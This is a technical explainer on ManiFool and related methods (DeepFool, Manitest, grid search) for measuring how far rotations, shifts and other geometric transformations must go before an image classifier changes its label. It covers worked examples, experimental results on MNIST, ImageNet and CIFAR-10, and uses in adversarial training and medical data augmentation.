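Manitest spends most of its time on transformations that don't fool the classifier, because it has to finish every nearer grid node first. ManiFool skips nearly all of them. At each step it finds the small transformation that most weakens the current label, applies it, and repeats until the label changes. Kanbak wrote the first version for a 2017 master's thesis and presented a revised one with colleagues at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2018. C4DT's catalogue entry *ManiFool*, last edited in 2024, lists the project as inactive.

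ManiFool is faster than Manitest, but Manitest needs only the classifier's labels, while ManiFool also needs its gradient, which measures how the classifier's output changes with each pixel. ManiFool therefore can't be used on classifiers without useful derivatives, or on those that an outsider can query but not inspect. It also can't guarantee that the transformation it finds is the smallest.

### DeepFool, the method behind it

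ManiFool adapts *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), a method for finding small pixel noise that fools a classifier. *DeepFool* starts with a two-label classifier, which calculates a number f(x) from the picture x and returns one label if f(x) is positive and the other if it is negative. The decision boundary is where f(x) = 0.

If f is linear, so that f(x) = wᵀx + b, the boundary is flat and the shortest way to it is at right angles. The smallest change that reaches it is

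r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²,

which has length |f(x)| / ‖w‖. A neural network isn't linear, but DeepFool treats it as linear for one step at a time. It replaces w with the gradient ∇f(x), takes the step, calculates a new gradient at the new picture and steps again, until the label changes. This is Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0. The steps often end almost exactly on the boundary, so DeepFool finally enlarges the total change by 2% to push the picture across.

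A classifier with many labels gives each label k a score f_k(x) and returns the label with the highest score. For each rival label, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the top score and the rival's score by the norm of the gap's gradient. For example, a rival that trails by 2 points with a gradient norm of 10 is an estimated 0.2 away, which is nearer than a rival that trails by 1 point with a gradient norm of 2, at an estimated 0.5. DeepFool steps towards the nearest rival and repeats the choice at every step.

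Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that fewer than three steps were usually enough to fool the classifier. On ImageNet photographs, the norm of the noise averaged 0.27% of the picture's norm for CaffeNet, a network closely modelled on AlexNet, and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, a deeper network from 2014.

They also warned that DeepFool is greedy, meaning that it takes the best available step each time and never revises earlier ones, so it may miss the smallest change. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, measured how much smaller the change could be. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet network with 50 layers, DeepFool's noise had a median norm of 0.31, while their improved method found noise with a median norm of 0.09. The improved method repeatedly returns to the original picture and moves from there at right angles to the boundary it has just found. DeepFool's sizes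 are therefore upper limits on the smallest change, and for a deep network they can be more than three times too high.

### One step of ManiFool

A DeepFool step changes each pixel independently, so it leaves the transformation manifold almost at once and ends at a noisy picture that no rotation or shift could produce. ManiFool keeps the idea of following the gradient but allows only steps along the manifold. With two labels, where f is positive for the original label, one iteration goes as follows:

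1. Calculate the derivative pictures ∂x/∂θᵢ at the current picture, one for each parameter of the group, and write them as the columns of a matrix J, the Jacobian. For a picture with n pixel values and a group with p parameters, J has n rows and p columns.
2. Calculate the gradient ∇f by backpropagation, the routine that is also used to train the network.
3. Calculate the direction u = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f, a list of p numbers.
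4. Choose how far to go in that direction, and add a fraction of the previous step.
5. Convert the result into a transformation, apply it and run the classifier. If the label has changed, stop. Otherwise begin again from the new picture.

In the formula in step 3, Jᵀ∇f lists how fast f changes with each parameter, for example per radian of rotation and per pixel of shift. JᵀJ is the matrix G from the definition of path length, and its inverse puts those rates on a common scale. The resulting u is the direction in which f falls fastest per unit of distance along the manifold. In the space of all pictures, the same movement is Ju, the projection of −∇f onto the tangent space.

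In step 4, DeepFool calculates the step length with a formula, but ManiFool uses a line search, which tries several lengths and keeps the one that lowers f the most. Kanbak first tried a constant length, but large steps sometimes moved the picture further from the boundary, and small steps made the search too slow. Trying several lengths takes fairly little time because the network can process all the trial pictures in one batch.

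The fraction of the previous step is called momentum. With λᵢ for the chosen length and γ for a constant fraction, the full update is

u⁽ⁱ⁾ = λᵢ û / ‖û‖ + γ u⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾,

where û is the direction from step 3. Momentum keeps the search moving the same way for a while even if the gradient briefly points back. Kanbak and colleagues report that the line search and momentum made the results more accurate and reduced the risk of getting stuck, but they don't give separate figures for the two.

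The line search picks the step that reduces f the most rather than the one that brings f to zero, so the last step can move the image well past the decision boundary. Shortening the final transformation until the label is about to change back would remove the excess, but the published algorithm does not do this.

### From a direction to a transformation

Step 5 has to turn a list of numbers, such as "0.1 of rotation, 2 of horizontal shift", into a transformation. Adding the derivative pictures to the current picture in those proportions wouldn't work, because the sum lies in the flat tangent space, not on the curved manifold.

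ManiFool uses matrices instead. If we write the point (x, y) as (x, y, 1), every similarity, affine or projective transformation becomes a 3-by-3 matrix. Each parameter has a generator, a matrix that describes a very small change in that parameter. The generator for rotation has the rows (0, −1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0). Multiply each generator Eⱼ by its number uⱼ, add them up to get a matrix X, and take the matrix exponential:

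τ = exp(X) = 1 + X + X²/2 + X³/6 + …, with X = Σ uⱼEⱼ,

where 1 stands for the identity matrix. The exponential has the same effect as repeating a tiny change very many times. If X contains only rotation by an angle θ, the series adds up to the ordinary rotation matrix for θ. The later terms matter. For a turn of 30°, stopping at 1 + X would also enlarge the picture by 13%, so the result would no longer be a pure rotation.

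The ideal conversion would follow a geodesic, the shortest path along the manifold, because the length of each step would then be exactly √(uᵀGu). For most groups, that path is impractical to calculate. Kanbak and colleagues instead use a retraction, a smooth rule that turns a direction in the tangent space into a movement along the manifold and is accurate for very small steps. The matrix exponential is one such rule, but Kanbak points out that it would follow geodesics exactly only if the measure of length had a symmetry called bi-invariance, and that no such measure exists for rotations combined with shifts.

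Each step transforms a picture that earlier steps have already transformed. If the program did this literally, every interpolation would blur the picture a little more, and the classifier might react to the blur. Kanbak therefore combines all the transformations so far into one, τ₀ ∘ τ₁ ∘ … ∘ τᵢ, and applies it to the original picture, so each trial picture is interpolated only once.

### A picture with three pixels

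A picture with three pixels and a transformation group with two parameters can illustrate the projection. The first parameter changes only the first pixel, at a rate of 1, and the second changes only the second pixel, at a rate of 2. The third pixel never changes, so J has the columns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0). At the current picture, f = 1 and ∇f = (0.6, 0.8, 3).

The calculation runs:

- JᵀJ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 4.
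- Jᵀ∇f = (0.6, 1.6).
- u = −(0.6/1, 1.6/4) = −(0.6, 0.4).
- Ju = −(0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.

To first order, moving by Ju changes f by ∇f · Ju = −(0.36 + 0.64) = −1, from 1 to 0, so the decision boundary is 1 unit away along the manifold.

DeepFool can change all three pixels, so its distance to the boundary is f / ‖∇f‖ = 1/√(0.36 + 0.64 + 9) = 1/√10, or about 0.32. This is less than a third of ManiFool's distance, and the whole difference comes from the third pixel, which accounts for nine tenths of the squared length of the gradient but which no transformation in the group can use.

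The example also shows why the inverse of JᵀJ is needed. In Jᵀ∇f = (0.6, 1.6), the second parameter's rate is much larger than the first's, partly because one unit of it changes the picture twice as much. A search that followed these raw rates would rely too heavily on the second parameter and reach the boundary after 1.11 units instead of 1.

In real pictures, far more of the gradient lies outside the tangent space. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, while the tangent space has at most eight dimensions for the groups considered here. Results on handwritten digits give a rough idea of how much larger a change must be when it is restricted to the manifold. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues needed noise of 0.20 times the picture's norm to fool a small convolutional network on MNIST, while ManiFool's average for similarity transformations on another small network was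 1.26. The networks differ, and a path along the manifold is longer than the straight line between its ends, so only the general size of the gap is meaningful.

### Several rival labels

With more than two labels, ManiFool runs a separate search for each rival. For the original label a and a rival l, it uses the lead

g_l(x) = f_a(x) − f_l(x)

in place of f, and follows the gradient that reduces this lead. The search stops as soon as the classifier returns any label other than a, even if it isn't l. A search that aims to turn a 4 into a 9 may end with a 7, which still counts as fooling the classifier.

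After all the searches finish, ManiFool measures the transformations they found and keeps the smallest. Comparing the finished results is safer than relying on the first estimate, because a rival class that looks close at first can turn out to need a large transformation.

ImageNet has 1,000 labels, and 999 searches for each picture would take too long. Kanbak and colleagues therefore run only the searches for the rival labels that score highest on the original picture. The running time is proportional to the number of rivals and to the maximum number of steps in each search. Adding parameters increases it much less than in Manitest. The time to calculate (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ grows with the square of the number of parameters, so doubling them from four to eight roughly quadruples it, but for a deep network backpropagation takes most of the time.

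### Measuring along a straight path

ManiFool returns a transformation but not its geodesic distance. Fast marching could compute the distance, but Kanbak and colleagues avoided Manitest because fast marching requires too much computation. They instead measure the length of one direct path from the original image to the transformed one.

They find the matrix X whose exponential is the final transformation, and apply growing fractions of it to the original picture. If ManiFool ended with a turn of 20°, for example, the path might consist of the picture turned by 0°, 1°, 2° and so on up to 20°. The estimate is the sum of the pixel distances between neighbours:

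d̂ = ‖x₁ − x₀‖ + ‖x₂ − x₁‖ + … + ‖x_N − x_{N−1}‖.

The distance depends only on the final transformation, so an indirect search gives the same distance as a direct one that ends at the same transformation.

Short steps keep the sum close to the length of the direct path. But the direct path may not be the shortest one, so the estimate can be too high however short the steps are.

The round spot from the worked example, two pixels wide and ten pixels from the centre of rotation, shows how large this error can be. Suppose that rotations and shifts are both allowed and that the final transformation is a rotation about the centre. The direct path moves the spot along an arc. Because the spot is round, shifting it in a straight line to the same endpoint produces the same picture by a shorter path.

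| Turn | Score along the arc | Score along the shortest path | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 1.85 | 1.83 | 1% |
| 90° | 5.55 | 5.00 | 11% |
| 180° | 11.11 | 7.07 | 57% |

The spot is an extreme case, because turning it about its own centre adds no length to the path. For a real object, the short cut would also have to turn the object, which would make the path longer. The table still suggests that the estimate is good for small turns and doubtful for large ones.

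Kanbak found a correlation of 0.9988 between this estimate and fast marching, but that doesn't show how large the error is in practice, because the test covered only shifts, for which the direct path is already the shortest. According to Donoho and Grimes, the direct path is the shortest for shifts because shifting an image doesn't change its norm or the norm of its derivatives.

The argument holds as long as the object stays inside the frame, which is why Donoho and Grimes kept their test discs away from the borders. Kanbak's shifts went up to six pixels in each direction, while an MNIST digit usually has a margin of about four, so some shifts must have pushed part of the digit out of the frame. In the other cases, the test compared two numerical methods on a problem where they should agree.

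### ManiFool against Manitest

Kanbak and colleagues compared the two methods on 1,000 MNIST digits, using a network with two convolutional layers and allowing ManiFool at most 50 steps per search. They measured both methods' results along the direct path, so the scores differ only because the searches found different transformations. A lower score is better because both methods search for the smallest transformation. The times are averages per digit on a server without a graphics processor.

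| Transformations | ManiFool score | Manitest score | ManiFool time | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.6 s | 2.7 s |
| Rotations and shifts | 1.40 | 1.33 | 3.6 s | 23.9 s |
| Scalings and shifts | 1.41 | 1.32 | 6.2 s | 34.6 s |
| Similarity transformations | 1.26 | 1.25 | 3.1 s | 29.5 s |

For shifts alone, which have two parameters, ManiFool takes about as long as Manitest and its score is 9% higher, so there is no reason to use it if Manitest is available. With all four parameters, ManiFool's score is within 1% of Manitest's and it takes about a tenth of the time. Going from two parameters to four increases Manitest's time about elevenfold but hardly changes ManiFool's.

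Manitest can miss smaller transformations between its grid nodes, so its near tie with ManiFool on similarity transformations doesn't show that ManiFool found the true minimum. Where there is enough compute for both methods, running both on each picture and keeping the smaller result would give a tighter upper limit than either method alone.

The network was also easy for a gradient method. The smallest noise that fools a classifier must meet the decision boundary at right angles. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested DeepFool's noise by measuring the cosine of the angle between it and a line perpendicular to the boundary, where 1 is a perfect result. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the cosine was 0.89 for LeNet, a small convolutional network, but only 0.14 for the 18-layer ResNet-18.

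ManiFool moves in far fewer dimensions than DeepFool, so these figures don't apply to it directly. But they give reason to doubt that a 1% gap on a two-layer network would also hold for a deep one. Kanbak and colleagues did not measure the gap on larger networks, where they used only ManiFool.

### Where the search gets stuck

The earlier version in Kanbak's thesis did much worse on shifts. It fooled a network of the same design on only 60.7% of the digits, although a large enough shift pushes any digit out of the frame. The success rate rose with the number of parameters:

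| Transformations | Parameters | Digits on which ManiFool succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 2 | 60.7% |
| Rotations and shifts | 3 | 92.6% |
| Similarity transformations | 4 | 96.0% |
| Affine transformations | 6 | 99.1% |
| Projective transformations | 8 | 99.2% |

Kanbak attributes many of the failures to local minima. Suppose the lead of "4" over "9" for some digit is 1.0 in its original position, and becomes 0.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3 and −0.2 as the digit moves one, two, three, four and five pixels to the right. A shift of five pixels fools the classifier, but a search that only takes steps that reduce the lead stops at two pixels, because the lead is higher on both sides. Manitest avoids this problem because it doesn't use the lead and continues to the next node regardless.

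The search stops where Jᵀ∇f = 0. The gradient may still be large there, but it is perpendicular to the tangent space, as with the third pixel in the small example. This happens easily when there are only two parameters. When there are more, a slight rotation or change of size may still reduce f at a point that is a minimum for shifts, which fits the rising success rates.

Another weakness of the thesis version was that, like DeepFool, it chose the nearest rival class again at every step. If "9" is nearest at one position and the search has to move right to approach it, but "7" is nearest at the next position and the search has to move left, it goes back and forth between the two without ever crossing a boundary.

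The published version targets a single competing class throughout each search, so it no longer switches between classes. It also adds momentum, which can carry the search past a shallow local minimum. In the thesis, ManiFool's scores were 19% higher than Manitest's for translations and 25% higher for similarity transformations, compared with 9% and 1% in the published paper.

The improvement made ManiFool much slower, probably because of the separate search for each rival class. For similarity transformations, the thesis version took 0.22 seconds per digit and the published version took 3.1 seconds. Manitest took about the same time in both studies (27.5 and 29.5 seconds), so ManiFool went from being more than a hundred times as fast as Manitest to about ten times as fast.

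Kanbak's averages leave out the digits on which ManiFool failed. If the missing 39% needed larger shifts, the averages make the network look less invariant than it is. Manitest's average for shifts was 1.38 on the digits on which ManiFool succeeded and 1.54 in the later published comparison, which hints that the missing digits did need larger shifts. If the later average covers all the digits, and the networks and samples are alike, the missing digits would have averaged about 1.79.

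That estimate is rough because Kanbak and colleagues give no success rates in the published paper, so we can't tell how often the new version failed or whether they left the failures out of the averages. If the search fails on the most robust pictures, leaving them out can make a classifier look less robust than it is. Successful searches that find needlessly large transformations have the opposite effect.

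### Projecting an adversarial image back onto the manifold

Kanbak's thesis contains a second algorithm, iterative projection, which doesn't appear in the published paper. It separates two steps that ManiFool combines. First it adds noise to the image to change the classifier's label, and the resulting adversarial image need not be a transformed copy of the original. Then it looks for the transformation whose result is closest to that adversarial image in pixel distance. If the transformed image fools the classifier, the algorithm stops. If not, it makes a new adversarial image from the transformed one and projects again.

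The three-pixel picture shows why ordinary DeepFool noise is a poor target. DeepFool's free step there is −(0.06, 0.08, 0.3). Moving to the nearest picture that the transformations can reach leaves the third pixel unchanged, so the step becomes −(0.06, 0.08, 0). This step has length 0.1, only a tenth of the way to the boundary. If the noise pointed entirely off the manifold, the nearest transformed picture would be the current one and the search would not move. For transformation groups, Kanbak therefore restricts DeepFool to the tangent space, and also doubles its noise so that the steps don't become tiny near the boundary.

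On MNIST, the two algorithms from the thesis had almost opposite strengths.

| Transformations | ManiFool: success | ManiFool: score | Projection: success | Projection: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 60.7% | 1.63 | 99.9% | 2.05 |
| Rotations and shifts | 92.6% | 1.65 | 82.2% | 1.63 |
| Similarity transformations | 96.0% | 1.54 | 83.0% | 1.67 |

Iterative projection succeeds on almost every digit when only shifts are allowed, because its second stage moves the image toward a fixed target image instead of reducing the original label's lead, so a local minimum in that lead can't trap it. Its average score for shifts is higher than ManiFool's, partly because nothing in the method keeps the geodesic distance small. The two averages also cover different sets of digits, and the digits that only iterative projection could fool may well have needed larger shifts.

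Its failures with rotation and scaling come from how it searches for the closest transformation. It uses gradient descent on the parameters, with the gradient Jᵀ(x_τ − x̂), where x_τ is the transformed picture and x̂ is the target. This gradient lacks the factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ that ManiFool uses to make the parameters comparable, so a parameter that changes the picture strongly gets far too large a share of each step.

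The round spot is ten pixels to the right of the centre, so a small rotation moves it ten times as far per radian as a shift does per pixel. Suppose the target lies equally far up and to the right, and the algorithm can use only rotation, which moves the spot up, and horizontal shift. The algorithm's step then includes ten times as many radians of rotation as pixels of shift. Because each radian also has ten times the effect, the spot moves up a hundred times as far as it moves to the right. Kanbak reports that one parameter often dominated the result in this way and sometimes stopped the algorithm from converging. The problem hardly arises with shifts alone, because their parameters have similar effects.

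Better scaling would probably repair much of this, and Kanbak's own formula for ManiFool already contains it. The thesis doesn't test the combination.

Iterative projection can also handle families of transformations that aren't groups, which ManiFool can't. Kanbak tried an extreme one, in which every pixel moves independently. For a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, that gives 100,352 parameters, and the algorithm still found a fooling transformation in less than a minute. The transformed pictures looked unchanged. But a family with so much freedom has little in common with rotating or shifting an object. Kanbak found that a network's score for these transformations tended to follow its score for DeepFool noise, which suggests that the search was mostly finding pixel noise.

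## What ManiFool measured on ImageNet networks, and training on its images

ManiFool is fast enough to measure networks that are too large for Manitest. In 2018, Kanbak and colleagues used it on seven networks trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, three VGG networks from 2014 and three ResNets from 2015. The number in a name such as VGG-16 or ResNet-50 is the number of layers. A VGG network is a plain stack of layers, while a ResNet adds connections that skip some layers, which makes deep networks easier to train.

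Each network's scores are averages of ManiFool's results on 5,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set, for similarity transformations and for affine ones. Scores vary widely between photographs, so a network with a high average can still be very fragile on some of them. In the paper's supplementary material, for example, ResNet-18 relabelled a golf ball as a baseball only at a distance of 7.47, but a rocking chair as a patio at 0.11.

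### Random transformations of a given size

The invariance score describes the worst case. That suits an attacker, who can search for the weakest point, but a camera that someone has knocked tilts in no particular direction. Kanbak and colleagues therefore also measured how far a random transformation has to go before it is as likely as not to change the label:

r(f) = the smallest r for which P( f(I_τ) ≠ f(I), given that τ has size r ) ≥ 0.5.

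The size is again the geodesic distance divided by the norm of the picture, and the probability is over the choice of both picture and transformation. The threshold of one half is a convention, and another value would also work.

To produce a random transformation of size r, the method picks a random direction in the tangent space and follows the direct path in that direction in small steps, adding up the pixel distances. Once the total passes r, a binary search finds the exact stopping point. In some directions the total never reaches r. For example, if a photograph is enlarged repeatedly, a single colour eventually fills the frame, and further enlargement changes nothing. The method discards such directions and draws new ones, so for large r the sample is biased towards directions in which the total can grow the most.

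Kanbak and colleagues drew ten transformations for each of 5,000 photographs at every distance they tested, up to 10. This gave 50,000 labels per distance for each network and transformation group. The measure uses no gradients and doesn't search for a transformation that fools the network, so it can't get stuck in a local minimum.

A network can rank differently on the two measures because a few weak directions lower the worst-case score but hardly affect the random one. Suppose network A changes its label at a distance of 1 in one direction out of fifty and at a distance of 6 in the others, while network B changes its label at a distance of 3 in every direction. B is more invariant in the worst case (3 against 1), but A is more invariant to random transformations (6 against 3). Ten random draws would miss A's weak directions on about 82% of pictures.

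### Depth and invariance

Within each network family, invariance to both similarity and affine transformations increased with the number of layers, whether measured with random transformations or with the smallest ones that fooled the network. Fawzi and Frossard had found the same trend in networks of one to three layers, and Kanbak and colleagues extended it to networks of up to 50 layers.

Kanbak's thesis contains a hint that the gains shrink as networks get deeper. When every pixel could move independently, the score, measured by pixel distance, rose by 13% from ResNet-18 to ResNet-34, but only by 3% from ResNet-34 to ResNet-50 and by another 4% to ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers as ResNet-50. However, these scores may be more informative about pixel noise than about rotations and shifts.

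Depth was a poor guide to invariance across network families. ResNet-18 has two more layers than VGG-16 but was less invariant. The number of learned parameters was no better a guide, since VGG-16 has more of them than ResNet-50 but was less invariant. The worst-case and random measures were correlated but didn't rank the networks in exactly the same order. Kanbak and colleagues give the example of ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, which did better than the VGG networks against random transformations.

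All seven networks are now old. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) examines newer image encoders, including CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn a picture into a list of numbers that other software can use. The numbers stayed similar when the picture was rotated by up to about 30° and became less similar at larger angles. This suggests that newer encoders are also only partly invariant, but similar numbers don't guarantee the same label, and the paper didn't search for the worst transformation.

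### Why depth may not be the cause

The deeper ResNets were also more accurate. Kanbak reports ImageNet error rates of 30.2% for ResNet-18, 26.7% for ResNet-34 and 23.9% for ResNet-50, so the results fit the claim that more accurate networks are more invariant just as well as the claim that deeper ones are. The deeper networks also have more parameters, and ResNet-50 uses a different kind of building block from the other two.

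In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), Gruver, Finzi and colleagues compared 410 image classifiers, enough to start separating these influences. They measured how fast a network's output changes at the start of a shift, rotation or shear. When the output is a classifier's label scores, these are the rates that ManiFool calculates as Jᵀ∇f. A low rate means that the scores are nearly invariant to small transformations, but it doesn't measure the distance to the decision boundary.

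More accurate networks had lower rates. Among networks of equal accuracy, convolutional networks had no significant advantage over vision transformers, which cut the picture into patches and have much less built-in handling of shifts. Larger networks of the same design also tended to have lower rates, so depth may well help, but it isn't necessary. Gruver and colleagues compared three versions of ResNeXt-50, a close relative of ResNet-50, that differed only in their training. A better training recipe or more training data reduced the rate for shifts at least as much as blur pooling, a design change meant to make networks less sensitive to shifts.

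*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that global average pooling, which replaces each filter's responses with their average over the whole picture, made networks more robust to shifts but not to rotation or scaling. A single score for similarity transformations can't show which of these a network handles badly.

Kanbak and colleagues tested only seven networks, so they couldn't separate the effect of depth from those of accuracy, size and training. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) has a similar limit. It relates accuracy to how networks respond to shifts and rotations, but it covers six networks and reports only "some evidence" that handling shifts consistently inside the network helps accuracy. A proper test of depth would require training many networks that differ only in their number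 of layers, repeating each training run from several random starting points, and comparing networks of similar accuracy.

### How a weak search could change the ranking

ManiFool's scores are upper estimates. They can rank networks in the wrong order if the overestimate differs between networks, though the ranking would still be correct if every score were 10% too high. Suppose the true scores of two networks are 2.0 and 1.9, and ManiFool overestimates the first by 5% and the second by 15%. It then reports 2.10 and 2.19, which puts them in the wrong order.

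The excess might also grow with depth, since DeepFool's directions are much less accurate on ResNet-18 than on LeNet. If the same is true of ManiFool, deeper networks will look more invariant than they are.

The random measure also rises with depth, and it involves no search, so the trend within each family is probably real and not the result of a poor search. Small differences between two networks' worst-case scores are less reliable.

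### Fine-tuning on fooling transformations

Adversarial training means training a network on images that fool it, each with its correct label. Kanbak and colleagues tried this with a ResNet-18 they had already trained on CIFAR-10. They used ManiFool to find affine transformations that changed the label the network gave an image. They then fine-tuned the network, meaning they continued its training, on the transformed images at half the previous learning rate.

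For comparison, they also fine-tuned the network on the ordinary training images, to show the effect of extra training alone, and on images changed by random affine transformations whose size equalled the median size of the ManiFool ones. They trained each version for five epochs, or passes through the data. The table gives the invariance scores for affine transformations after the first epoch, averaged over 5,000 test images.

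| Extra training | Invariance score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.13 |
| Ordinary images | 1.10 |
| Random transformations | 1.55 |
| ManiFool transformations | 1.78 |

Training on ManiFool images raised the score by 0.65, or 58%. Training on randomly transformed images, which require no search, achieved about two thirds of that gain. The two sets of transformations are only approximately matched, because the random ones were all the same size while ManiFool's varied. Some of ManiFool's advantage may come from this variety rather than from its choice of directions.

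The fine-tuned network was also more robust to random transformations. At a distance of 2.5, the rate at which they changed its labels fell by more than 20%, measured with 20 transformations for each of 5,000 test images. But its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by 0.6 percentage points.

### More invariant, or only harder for ManiFool to attack?

ManiFool both produced the training images and measured the result, so the rise to 1.78 has two possible explanations. Training may have made the network more invariant, meaning that its decision boundary moved further from the images. Or it may have changed the gradients so that ManiFool takes a longer route or gets stuck, even though small transformations that fool the network still exist.

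The lower error on random transformations suggests that the gain in invariance is real, since that test doesn't use ManiFool. But it can't confirm the size of the worst-case gain, because random samples can miss a few directions in which the network is weak. The network trained on random transformations wasn't trained on ManiFool's images, yet its ManiFool score still rose from 1.13 to 1.55, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on training with the method used to measure it.

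A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 included an independent check, which is missing here. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) describes a 32-layer ResNet trained with a gradient search for harmful rotations and shifts. The network classified 91.8% of ordinary test images correctly, and its accuracy fell only to 89.9% under the same kind of gradient search. The independent check, which tried 775 evenly spaced combinations of rotation and shift on each image, reduced accuracy to 69.7%.

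So the gradient attack found only a small part of the network's remaining weakness. The training had still worked, since under the same 775 combinations a network with standard training got only 9.5% of the images right, and one trained on random rotations and shifts got 58.3%.

This gradient search looks for the most harmful transformation within a fixed range, whereas ManiFool looks for the smallest one that changes the label, so the size of the discrepancy doesn't carry over directly to ManiFool. The evidence suggests that the ManiFool-trained network did become more invariant, but that its score of 1.78 may well exaggerate the improvement. Measuring the network with Manitest over the four-parameter similarity group, before and after fine-tuning, would have helped settle the question.

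### ManiFool images as extra training data in medicine

Paschali, Simson and colleagues (2019), in *Data Augmentation with Manifold Exploring Geometric Transformations for Increased Performance and Robustness*, used a version of ManiFool to enlarge medical data sets, which are often small. They wanted useful training images rather than images that fool a classifier, so after a transformation changes the predicted label, their method shrinks the last step until the original label returns. The resulting image lies just inside the decision boundary.

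The researchers used two collections of medical images. Dermofit has 1,300 photographs of skin lesions in ten classes, and DDSM has 11,617 regions cut from the mammograms of 1,861 patients, which radiologists labelled as normal, benign or malignant. The researchers added one transformed image for every original and trained three kinds of network (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and InceptionV3). Separate networks that were not used in the final tests guided the search for transformations. The tests used random transformations instead of ManiFool, which avoids much of the circularity in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

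The next table compares this method with ordinary augmentation with random rotations and horizontal flips. It gives the percentage of test images that each network labelled correctly before and after random affine transformations.

| Data and network | Original images: ordinary | Original images: ManiFool | Transformed images: ordinary | Transformed images: ManiFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 78.6 | 81.3 | 69.6 | 79.0 |
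| Skin, VGG-16 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 73.9 | 80.1 |
| Skin, InceptionV3 | 80.5 | 82.8 | 70.6 | 78.8 |
| Mammograms, ResNet-18 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 68.5 | 79.7 |
| Mammograms, VGG-16 | 83.8 | 84.4 | 65.5 | 80.9 |
| Mammograms, InceptionV3 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 64.2 | 73.3 |

The gain was between 6 and 15 percentage points on transformed images. On original images, it was about two points for skin lesions and less for mammograms, where InceptionV3 gained nothing. Paschali and colleagues describe a consistent improvement of about two points across data sets and networks, but the mammogram results don't support this.

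The comparison also favours ManiFool because its affine transformations include shifts, rescaling and slanting. The test images contained these changes too, but ordinary augmentation had prepared the other networks only for rotations and flips. From this comparison alone, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from searching for the decision boundary and how much from training on a wider range of changes. Random affine transformations of matching size, which Kanbak and colleagues included in their experiment, are a fairer comparison.

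The networks were also tested on projective transformations, which neither kind of training had covered. For skin lesions, ManiFool augmentation raised accuracy by 10 to 14 points over ordinary augmentation, to between 54% and 63%. For mammograms, it also did better than ordinary augmentation, but the best network got only 32% right, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing among three labels.

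Paschali and colleagues also tested the skin-lesion networks on HAM10000, a separate collection with seven classes in common. Compared with ordinary augmentation, training on ManiFool's images raised accuracy from 31.0% to 34.2% for VGG-16 and from 25.2% to 30.1% for InceptionV3, but left it at 38.5% for ResNet-18. The method therefore did little to solve the larger problem of making a network trained on one collection of images work well on another.

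The searches also produced an average geodesic distance for each network that guided them. For skin lesions, ResNet-18 had the lowest at 2.13, followed by VGG-16 at 2.66 and InceptionV3 at 3.39. For mammograms, ResNet-18 had the highest at 1.51, and the other two were both at 1.24. ResNet-18's ranking below VGG-16 on ImageNet therefore doesn't predict which of the two will be more invariant on another kind of image.

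## Grid search against gradients: the 2019 study of rotations and translations

ManiFool follows the classifier's gradient to find a small transformation that fools it. Engstrom and colleagues compared a gradient search with two methods that don't use gradients. They first released their study in 2017 and presented it in 2019 at ICML, a machine learning conference. For most of the pictures where a small rotation and shift could fool the classifier, the gradient search found no such change, while a grid search through 775 combinations did.

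### A fixed range instead of the smallest change

Manitest and ManiFool look for the smallest transformation that changes a label. Engstrom and colleagues instead fix a range in advance and ask whether anything inside it makes the classifier wrong. They allow rotations of up to 30° either way, combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's size in each direction. That is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 24 pixels for ImageNet. The result is an accuracy instead of a distance:

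worst-case accuracy = the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every transformation in the range.

The study compares the classifier's output with the correct label, not with the label the classifier gave the original picture. A picture that the classifier already gets wrong therefore counts as a failure, even if rotating or shifting it never changes the label.

Worst-case accuracy is easy to use. If a camera mount can't tilt by more than 30°, worst-case accuracy over that range is the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly at every possible tilt. But it doesn't measure how much rotation is needed to cause a failure. Suppose network A first fails at 5° on every picture, and network B at 25°. Both have a worst-case accuracy of zero, but an invariance score would show that B tolerates five times as much rotation.

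The invariance score has the opposite weakness, because it's an average. If one network fails at a distance of 0.2 on half the pictures and 3.0 on the other half, and another fails at 1.6 on all of them, both score 1.6. Over a range up to a distance of 1, the first would get half the pictures wrong and the second none. Measuring worst-case accuracy over several ranges, from narrow to wide, would give both kinds of information, since each accuracy shows how many pictures have their nearest failure inside that range.

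Like the invariance score, worst-case accuracy comes out too high if the search misses a fooling transformation.

### Three attacks

Engstrom and colleagues searched the same range in three ways:

- The first-order attack starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 steps in the direction that most increases the network's loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. Each step covers 1% of the parameter's range, and the search can't leave the range.
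- Worst-of-10 tries ten random combinations and keeps the one on which the network does worst.
- The grid search tries five horizontal shifts, five vertical shifts and 31 angles, which makes 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 combinations.

The first attack needs the network's gradient. The other two need only its outputs, so an outsider who can submit pictures could use them.

The networks were a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, all with standard training. The table gives the percentage of test pictures they labelled correctly.

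| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 99.3 | 92.6 | 76.0 |
| One random transformation | 94.2 | 60.9 | 63.4 |
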